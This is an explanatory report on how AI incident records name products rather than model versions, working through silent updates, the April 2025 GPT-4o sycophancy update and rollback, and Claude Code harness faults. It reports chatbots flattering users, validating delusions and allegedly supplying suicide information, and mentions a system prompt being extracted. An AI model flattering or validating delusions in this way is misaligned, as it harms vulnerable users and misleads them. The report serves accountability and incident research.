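# Attributing AI incidents to model versions when products are updated without notice

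## What an incident report names and what produced the output

Several public databases collect AI incidents, which are roughly events in which an AI system contributed to harm. Their records usually identify the system by its product name, such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Over the years, one product name covers many models and settings, and companies change these often, sometimes without saying so. Version attribution means establishing which model and settings produced the output involved in an incident. It matters most to people studying whether AI failures become more or less common as models become more capable, because they need to know how capable the model in each incident was, and the records mostly identify only the product.

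Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning and psychosis. *Incident 1166*, the case's entry in the AI Incident Database (a public archive of AI harms), identifies the system involved only as "ChatGPT". Nobody knows which trained weights, system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and settings produced the answer he read, or on which day in late 2023 or 2024. Eichenberger and colleagues (2025), the doctors who documented the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had no log of the conversation and inferred from the timeline that he had used either "ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer also included bromide, with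 no specific health warning. They describe no matching query to 4.0, so the test does not rule out either version.

The record's date does not help identify the model either. The database gives 5 August 2025, which is when the case report was published, according to an editor's note. The man was in hospital in 2024. Anyone relying on the recorded date would look at the models ChatGPT offered in the summer of 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o3-pro, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists as added to ChatGPT in May and June of that year.

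Some records are even coarser because they combine several incidents. In the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the entry *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026) covers a student's fatal overdose in California, a poisoning case in South Korea and a shooting in Florida. The users in these cases may well have received answers from three different models.

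### What counts as an incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated", meaning that it played an important role in the chain of events. The OECD's narrower definition, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of certain rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard". A near miss can therefore be an incident under the first definition but not the second. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*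 (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats as unsettled both whether near misses should count and whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. Two tallies of "AI incidents" may differ for these reasons alone, regardless of how they handle model versions.

An incident record is a database entry that summarises one such event. A record that names only the product is acceptable for its own purposes. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly, to include interfaces, tools, data, operators and workflows as well as the model, and they accept records where the exact model is unknown. Problems arise when someone uses the same records to learn about models.

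### The layers behind a product name

The output of a named product depends on its model version and its configuration. A model version is one fixed set of weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns input into output. The configuration is everything around the weights that affects the output: the system prompt, reasoning effort, memory, tools, filters, context handling and serving software.

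In a product like ChatGPT, only the developer can change the weights. Users tend to notice a change when the model also gets a new name, as when OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on paid ChatGPT plans on 9 July 2026. But even a named change can make it unclear which version produced an output. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with newer models, so one long chat may contain output from two versions.

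Developers also change a model's weights without changing its name. They can do this after release through more post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant and shapes its tone, its refusals and its handling of delicate subjects. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress more accurately and kept the name. The GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 also kept its public name. Users may sense a shift in tone, and developers often publish a short notice, but it may not specify which part of the product changed. The notice for GPT-5.5 Instant dated 28 May 2026 describes answers that are easier to read and better paced, without specifying whether new weights or new instructions produced them.

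The system prompt can be changed by the model's developer or by a deployer, a company that builds its own product on someone else's model. Whether a user notices a change depends on how odd the result is. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two such changes. In May 2025 a modified prompt led Grok, xAI's chatbot, to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which was hard to miss. Few users would have noticed when Anthropic added an instruction in September 2024 that its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet should not call news from after its training cutoff unverified or a rumour.

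The harness is the software that wraps a model in a product, gives it context and tools, and carries out its actions. The product's maker controls it. Ezell and colleagues, who call it scaffolding, describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it did not receive some of the terminal's error messages. To the user, this looks like a weak model. Changes to a harness can be just as hard to see. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 30 October 2026 the company's service for building agents began condensing long histories by default, in the background while the agent works.

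Memory and tools are the layer users control most, because they choose what to connect and what the product may remember, though the provider decides what is available. When OpenAI removed canvas, a writing and coding workspace, from GPT-5.5 Instant, anyone who relied on it would have noticed. The effect of stored memories is less visible. Two people who type the same question to the same model version on the same day may be giving it different input, because their histories differ. Eichenberger and colleagues similarly noted that without their patient's earlier messages, they could not know what he had read.

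A router decides which of several models answers each message, based on the developer's rules and the user's plan, choices and recent usage. Since March 2026, paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking have had answers from GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select in the menu. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but a user who did not ask has little to report later about which model answered.

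The last component is the serving software, which runs the model on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that updates to request routing, safety classifiers and sampling (the step that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour even though the weights have not changed. Faults in the software around a model can have larger effects. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and it advised developers to rerun their evaluations. Before the fix, a user would have seen only that the model handled images poorly.

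A silent update is a change to the model version or configuration that the provider does not tell users about at the time, even if it discloses the change later. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking and mistakenly included the "Extended" setting, which users choose when they want more reasoning. The notice in the release notes is dated 4 February, so someone who reported a failure in the 25 days between had no reason to mention the setting. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week earlier, after its monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags. The release notes list the rollback but not the deployment.

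### Names that stay fixed and names that move

Developers who use a model through a programming interface (API) instead of an app must name the model in every request. These names are more exact than the ones in the news, though not all in the same way.

A public model name, such as GPT-4o or GPT-5.5 Instant, is a label for people and can cover several model versions in succession. A dated snapshot is one version with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-5* presents snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that behaviour stays consistent. A moving alias is a name that the provider points at one snapshot now and at another later. Google changes the model behind its "latest" aliases with each new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in use in ChatGPT. It moved in June, August and October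 2026, and OpenAI's changelog gives the date of each move but not the snapshot's name.

A version-pinned endpoint is an API address that is supposed to keep serving one fixed model version. Users cannot tell from the form of a name whether it is pinned. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation. The company describes this confusion as a common misconception. Pinning fixes the model's weights, but the software that serves the model can still change.

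The history of an alias can be hard to reconstruct from outside the company. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked when gpt-4o had begun to point to its August 2024 snapshot, and a reply listed where each alias pointed at the time of the reply. In *Feature Request*, another forum user asked OpenAI for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's fast chat model so that the model behind published research results would not change. These forum users work with model names every day, but the man with bromide poisoning used ChatGPT, where a user sees at most a public model name.

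### From a count of incidents to a claim about capability

Anyone who uses incident records to argue that failures rise or fall as models become more capable has to make four inferences, each of which relies on the ones before it.

1. From the incident to a product name. This breaks when the source names the wrong product or merely "a chatbot", or when one record merges several events.
2. From the product name to a model version and configuration. This breaks when the name covered more than one of them at the time, or when nobody knows the time.
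3. From the version to a capability level, which is how well a model version performs on a stated set of tasks under a stated configuration. This breaks when the published score comes from a configuration unlike the one in the incident.
4. From a count to a rate, which is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use (in messages, say, or user-weeks) during which an incident could have happened. This breaks when nobody outside the company knows how much use each version had.

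Dividing in the last step can reverse a conclusion. If a newer version has twice as many incidents as an older one but four times as many messages, its incident rate is half as high.

*Incident 1166* passes the first step based on the patient's own account. At the second step, it narrows the model only to two public names, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each of which covered more than one version. That already makes the third step unreliable, because GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3.5 and the case should be counted under whichever model wrote the answer. An analyst who relied on the recorded date would assign it to neither.

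### Which version, and whether it caused the harm

Identifying the model version does not establish whether the AI caused the harm. To judge causation, Atherton and McGregor suggest a but-for test, in which the reviewer asks whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's output or action. They add that an implicated system need not be the only cause, and that calling it "implicated" does not imply a proven defect. The OECD framework also separates causation from version. Perset and colleagues make it mandatory to state how the system relates to the incident, with answers ranging from direct cause to human error, but leave the system's name and version optional.

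In the bromide case, both questions are open. The man had studied nutrition in college and had decided on his own to remove chloride from his diet. His doctors thought that what he read about swapping it for bromide probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. A full log with the exact version would show what the model wrote, but not how much of the harm came from the man's own plan. Conversely, a court could find that a chatbot's answer led to a death without anyone establishing which version gave it.

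The two inquiries overlap in practice, because one way to test a suspected cause is to run the same system again. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to state the exact model and system version. When a case is severe enough, they also want developers to be ready to give investigators access to the same version in the same runtime environment. Eichenberger and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind when they queried ChatGPT 3.5, though without the patient's earlier messages and possibly on different weights.

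## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, day by day

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's unusually full account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives most of the dates, and reporters later learned from employees which versions were involved. For a few weeks that spring, outsiders can therefore narrow down the model version much further than in the bromide case, and can test how far the date of an incident identifies the version behind it.

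### From the A/B tests to the rollback

OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, in which some users get a new version, the rest keep the old one, and the company compares how the two groups respond. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that engineers built many candidates and a handful reached A/B testing. The winner was a version employees came to call HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's account gives no dates for the tests.

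The general rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Complaints followed at once. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the restored version as one from late March, called GG.

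The contents of the system prompt are less certain. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the text before and after the change. The earlier prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe"; the later one included instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison (2025) pointed out on 30 April that OpenAI had not confirmed that removing the earlier line was part of the fix.

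The table lists the states that were all called GPT-4o, assuming that GG is the update dated 27 March in OpenAI's release notes. The prompt wording comes from Pliny.

| Period in 2025 | Users | Model version | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March to 24 April | Most users | GG | Wording not established |
| Before 24 April, exact dates unpublished | Small test groups | HH or another candidate | Wording not established |
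| 24 to 25 April | All users, during the rollout | GG or HH, depending on the account | Wording not established |
| 25 April to late 27 April | All users | HH | Match the user's tone |
| Late 27 April to 28 April | All users | HH | Patched to reduce flattery |
| 28 to 29 April | Free users switched first, paying users last | HH or GG | Probably still patched |
| 29 April to 12 May | All users | GG | Be direct, avoid flattery |
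| From 12 May | All users | GG, until the next change of weights | New instructions on generating images |

If Pliny's text is genuine, the rollback may not have returned ChatGPT exactly to its 23 April state, because the old weights could have been running under new instructions. The boundaries between rows are also imprecise, because OpenAI published no clock times and late Sunday night in California was already Monday in Europe. Even a saved conversation with timestamps on every message would leave the version in doubt on four or five of these days without the user's plan and account history.

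Neowin (2025) reported when HH was released that developers could not yet use it through the API, whereas The Decoder wrote that the alias chatgpt-4o-latest still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. If Neowin was right, outsiders may have been able to study HH only in ChatGPT, during the roughly five days it was available there.

OpenAI conceded on 2 May that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. The update was not strictly silent, however. Altman posted on 25 April that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", and OpenAI's release notes have an entry for that day. The entry describes better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a model "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", but nothing in it suggests that the model would flatter users more. The prompt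 change of 27 April has no entry, although Altman posted that fixes were on the way.

### How OpenAI trained the update, and why its tests missed the problem

Such updates were routine. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024. Its release notes also list five before the April 2025 update, dated 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024, and 29 January and 27 March 2025. The notes vary widely in what they disclose. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that it would like to say exactly how the answers differed but did not yet have good ways to measure this. On 27 March 2025, Willison (2025) complained that the notes for what looked like a significant upgrade were a single tweet.

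Each update involved new post-training. OpenAI starts from a base model and fine-tunes it on good answers written by people or by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The model's resulting behavior depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how it weights them.

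The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs have a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

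- frank answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

Training favours the frank answer when *w* is below 2/7, or about 29%, and flattery when it is above. A modest change in weighting can therefore reverse which answer the model learns to prefer, even though the scores from both signals stay the same. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI also saw cases in which a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

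Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on malicious users, with some tests of how the model answered questions about suicide or health. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on it.

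Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the user data was favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI sharply changed how ChatGPT responded to users without releasing a new model generation, changing the model's name, or lowering its performance on the skills OpenAI tested. Two versions with the same name and similar scores can therefore differ a great deal in how they answer someone who is distressed or deluded, and a count of incidents by public model name would combine them. OpenAI's account gives no figures on whether more people came to harm under HH than under GG.

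### The version OpenAI went back to

GG, the version OpenAI restored, was probably not a clean baseline. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, described it as having "more balanced behavior", but Altman had posted during the episode that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that these included GG. They report that OpenAI kept GG because going further back would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

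They also report that Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some may have arrived before 27 March, and those would concern the January version, not GG.

The evidence about how sycophantic GG was is thin, consisting of a remark by the chief executive, some emails and employees' recollections. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test that could have compared the versions. The evidence is still enough to show that conversations outside 24 to 29 April also involved a sycophantic model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place much of the harm they describe in the spring and summer of 2025, when GG was again the default.

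### Three incident records checked against the dates

The date of a harm is more useful for ruling out a version than for identifying one. A version released after the harm could have contributed only if the person had received it in an earlier test. If the harm came after the release, any version the person used in the preceding weeks or months may have contributed.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The record is dated 11 April 2025, the day he died. The rollout began 13 days later, so the general release of HH could not have been involved. His account could have been in one of the earlier tests, but this seems unlikely given their size.

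The date also does not identify a single earlier version. According to an editor's note, his first conversations about suicide were in January 2025, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries put them in March. If the January date is right, the conversations probably span at least three versions, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 29 January and again on 27 March. The version he used also depends on whether he had a paid subscription, since the November 2024 update went only to paying users. OpenAI has submitted the full transcripts to the court under seal, so outsiders cannot use them to narrow down the versions.

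The parents point to earlier changes. They allege in an amended complaint that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before their son's death, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the database links to the record. Attributing the case to the April update is inconsistent with the date, and the parents' allegation does not depend on that update.

Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, survived an overdose on 28 March 2025, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1569* (2026). He alleges that for weeks GPT-4o had confirmed his belief that he was Jesus. The overdose came one day after the March update and nearly four weeks before the rollout of HH. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes conversations from 16 February and 1 March, which would have run on the January version unless his account was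 in a test. The messages of 28 March could have come from either the January version or GG, depending on when the update reached his account.

His lawyers allege that the updates of November 2024 and January 2025, which he could have used, were attempts to deepen users' emotional attachment. They also cite OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers, but OpenAI wrote that about the April update, which it released four weeks after his overdose. The description may well fit the version he used too, given what Altman said about earlier updates, but OpenAI's admission does not cover that version.

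Sources also give different dates for this case. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *ChatGPT-4o Allegedly Exacerbates Bipolar Disorder, Leading to Self-Harm* (2026), uses the date of the lawsuit, 1 July 2026. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, so anyone going by the recorded date would look at the wrong models, as in the bromide case.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* is harder to use, because it combines several people's cases from reports published between March and June 2025. It is dated 13 June, more than six weeks after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, and the systems it lists are GPT-4o, GPT-4, Copilot, ChatGPT and therapy chatbots. The date excludes almost nothing, so one has to take the cases separately:

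- Police reportedly killed Alexander Taylor in April, after he had asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity. The month alone is compatible with GG, HH and the mixed days in between.
- Eugene Torres, a New York accountant, came to believe that he was living in a simulation. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* places this in May, after weeks of conversation. HH may have written some of the earlier messages, but by May OpenAI had already gone back to GG.
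- The remaining cases include psychiatric commitments and an arrest, for which the record's summary gives no dates.

A specific model tag can also conflict with the date. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o* page, which collects records linked to that model, includes the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon dated 22 April 2026, more than two months after GPT-4o had left ChatGPT. The boy's conversations may have taken place before that date, or he may have used the model through another service, since OpenAI kept it in the API. The tag may also be wrong.

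### Accounts that blame "the update"

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters attribute the change in the chatbot to "a series of updates" and do not assign the cases to any one update, but some later summaries do.

An AI-written explanation in the OECD monitor's entry *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* states that "the ChatGPT update led to" crises, hospitalisations and three confirmed deaths. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* identifies Raine as one of the three. He died before the April rollout, so if "the update" means the one OpenAI withdrew, the statement is wrong for at least one of the deaths, unless he was exposed to a test version. The Decoder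 blames "overly agreeable models", in the plural, which fits the dates better.

Other accounts create the same impression by placing events side by side. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* goes straight from the decision to release HH to the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, whereas the original article mentions the suits in its introduction, well before the story of HH. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responds to a June 2025 article about users' delusions and gives the 25 April update as background, although Torres, the best-documented user in that article, was in crisis after the rollback.

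The opposite error is to treat GPT-4o as a single version. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) calls it "an especially sycophantic version" of the chatbot. But the name covered at least seven versions over 21 months, counting the original, the five earlier updates and HH, and they were not equally sycophantic. The lawsuits' allegations may hold for several of them, but each plaintiff's case concerns the versions that person used. Tech Justice Law reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court joined one GPT-4o suit with similar cases, so more plaintiffs now face this problem together.

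### What OpenAI promised, and its release notes since

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch and to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models proactively, "subtle" or not, and to explain known limitations when it announced incremental updates. Outsiders can only partly check the promises about announcements against the release notes, because an undisclosed change would not appear there.

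OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce changes. On 12 May 2025, the notes recorded a small edit to GPT-4o's system instructions, meant to make sure it called the image tool when a user wanted a picture. In January 2026, an entry on GPT-5.2 Instant's more conversational personality had "system prompt" in its title, so readers could tell which layer had changed. But after making the promise, OpenAI also deployed a version of o4-mini without a note in mid-2025 and disclosed a cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time 25 days late. The notes mention each of these two changes only in an entry about fully or partly reversing it.

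OpenAI has done less well at disclosing known limitations. A June 2025 update to the voice feature came with a list of known problems, including lapses in audio quality and unintended sounds resembling adverts or music. The notes for updates to the text models' tone or style in October 2025 and in February, March and May 2026 list none.

The date on a note also may not show when its text was written. The entry for 29 April 2025 links to the account OpenAI published on 2 May, so the company must have edited the entry later without marking the change. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies such notes as they appear, first recorded an entry dated 23 November 2026 on 3 December, although it had recorded the 24 November entry the day it was dated. Either Releasebot missed the older entry for ten days or OpenAI added it late under an earlier date.

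On 29 October 2026 OpenAI announced another update that changed how much ChatGPT flatters users, this time to reduce it. The update to GPT-6 applied to people on the Free and Go plans and to those who were not signed in. For Plus and Pro subscribers it affected only the model that takes over once they reach their message limit. OpenAI stated clearly who would get the change, which it had not done in April 2025, but the name "GPT-6" still refers to more than one model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate list, "GPT-6" in the chat tab means GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free ones. The change in tone does not appear in that list, which for 29 October covers only larger usage allowances.

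## Behaviour changes when the model itself stays the same

In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI replaced one set of weights with another under the same name. A product can also get worse, or start producing harmful output, while its weights stay the same. The best-documented case is Claude Code, the harness in which Anthropic's Claude models work as coding agents. Users can see which model they are using, such as Opus 4.6, and in the spring of 2026 many complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the weights.

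### Three changes to Claude Code in seven weeks

The first change was to reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. More effort generally gives better output but takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance sooner. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its own tests had been much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

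On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made an edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed input, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, but clears it after a period of inactivity. A user who returned after more than an hour would therefore pay to process the whole history again. Anthropic planned to shorten the history by deleting the old reasoning once at that point, and then carry on as normal.

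Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was deleted. The model continued with less and less record of why it had made its choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

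On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor. The same day, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

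Anthropic explained the lower default to users in a dialog inside the product, but it did not know about the bug, and its report mentions no announcement of the length limit. Fortune (2026) quotes the company rejecting the charge that it had not been transparent, saying it had documented the causes in full. It published that full account 50 days after the first change, so a user who described a failure in early April had no reason to mention that the session had been idle.

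### What "Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" meant on a given day

The table shows the configurations for someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and left the effort setting alone.

| Period in 2026 | Default effort | Earlier reasoning, session never idle for over an hour | Earlier reasoning, session once idle for over an hour | Length limit in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Medium | Kept | Kept | No |
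| 26 March to 7 April | Medium | Kept | Deleted at every turn | No |
| 7 to 10 April | High | Kept | Deleted at every turn | No |
| 10 to 16 April | High | Kept | Kept, or deleted once on return | No |
| 16 to 20 April | High | Kept | Kept, or deleted once on return | Yes |

That makes at least five configurations in 47 days, all with the same weights. Suppose two programmers used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 1 April, and one worked without stopping while the other took a long lunch break. An incident report giving the correct product, model and date would be the same for both sessions, although the second programmer's model may have been losing its reasoning all afternoon.

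The table still simplifies what happened. Users could choose their own effort level. The idle column shows where the bug could occur, but an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 2.1.101 of the program, so anyone who had not installed that version presumably still had the bug after 10 April. The company also mentions "other prompt changes" that made the length limit more harmful, but does not give their dates.

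On 16 April the model name and the configuration changed together. In its first four days, Opus 4.7 ran under a length limit that Opus 4.6 had not had a week earlier. A user disappointed with the new model could have been reacting to the new weights or to the length limit.

None of the three changes affected developers who called the models directly through the API. These developers write their own system prompts, choose the effort level in each request and manage the conversation history. The changes did affect Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so some other companies' products may have had the same faults.

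Willison (2026) wrote the day after the report that the faults were in the harness, not the models. An investigator who sent a failed request from early April to Opus 4.6 through the API would therefore be testing the right weights but could easily find nothing wrong. For the same reason, a benchmark score measured through the API does not show how capable Opus 4.6 was for Claude Code users in March.

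### Why Anthropic took weeks to separate the causes

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March. Although it had its own code and a full list of its changes, at first it could not tell the complaints apart from the usual variation in user feedback. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together the reports looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. The lower default reached everyone who had not chosen a setting, the bug reached only some resumed sessions, and the length limit also applied to Opus 4.7, which was not yet in Claude Code when the other two faults were active. Some users would have seen an improvement on 7 April and others not until 10 April.

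The idle-session bug alone took more than a week to find and confirm. It had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and employees' everyday use. An internal message-queuing experiment and the display change both made it harder to reproduce. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. InfoQ (2026) adds that employees were using different builds from customers. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

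A drop of 3% is also hard to detect in a coding evaluation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports on 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, using three models and two harnesses. The score of the same model in the same harness varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even with the deliberate randomness in word choice turned off.

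If an evaluation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). Two runs would then differ by 3 points or more about one time in six even if the new instruction had no effect. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic does not state how noisy its evaluation was or whether the 3% is in percentage points. The calculation does suggest that a company can test a harmful instruction in good faith for weeks without detecting the harm.

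Outsiders could at least establish that something had changed. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model more often edited code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These changes closely match Anthropic's explanation, though its report does not confirm all her claims. New weights could also produce them, so such an audit cannot easily show whether the weights or another part of the product changed.

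### Serving faults that did reach the API

The API was a safe point of comparison in the spring of 2026, but not in the previous summer. In August and early September 2025, faults in the serving software degraded Claude's answers in both Anthropic's apps and its API. Some users suspected that the company was throttling results or had quietly changed its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributed the reported problems entirely to infrastructure bugs.

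Anthropic runs its models on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and also sells access to the models through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. A request's chance of being affected by a fault depended heavily on which service the customer used.

| Fault | Models and dates in 2025 | Anthropic's own services | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | About 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% at its peak | Under 0.0004% |
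| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Share not published | None | None |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Share not published | None | None |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more ordinary requests to those servers, and the worst hour was on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too. Some users therefore had repeated bad conversations while others had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted, even though only 0.8% of requests were misrouted at the start.

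The corrupted output was easier to recognise. A faulty setting on the servers that use Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that rarely fit the context. This could put a Thai greeting in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program.

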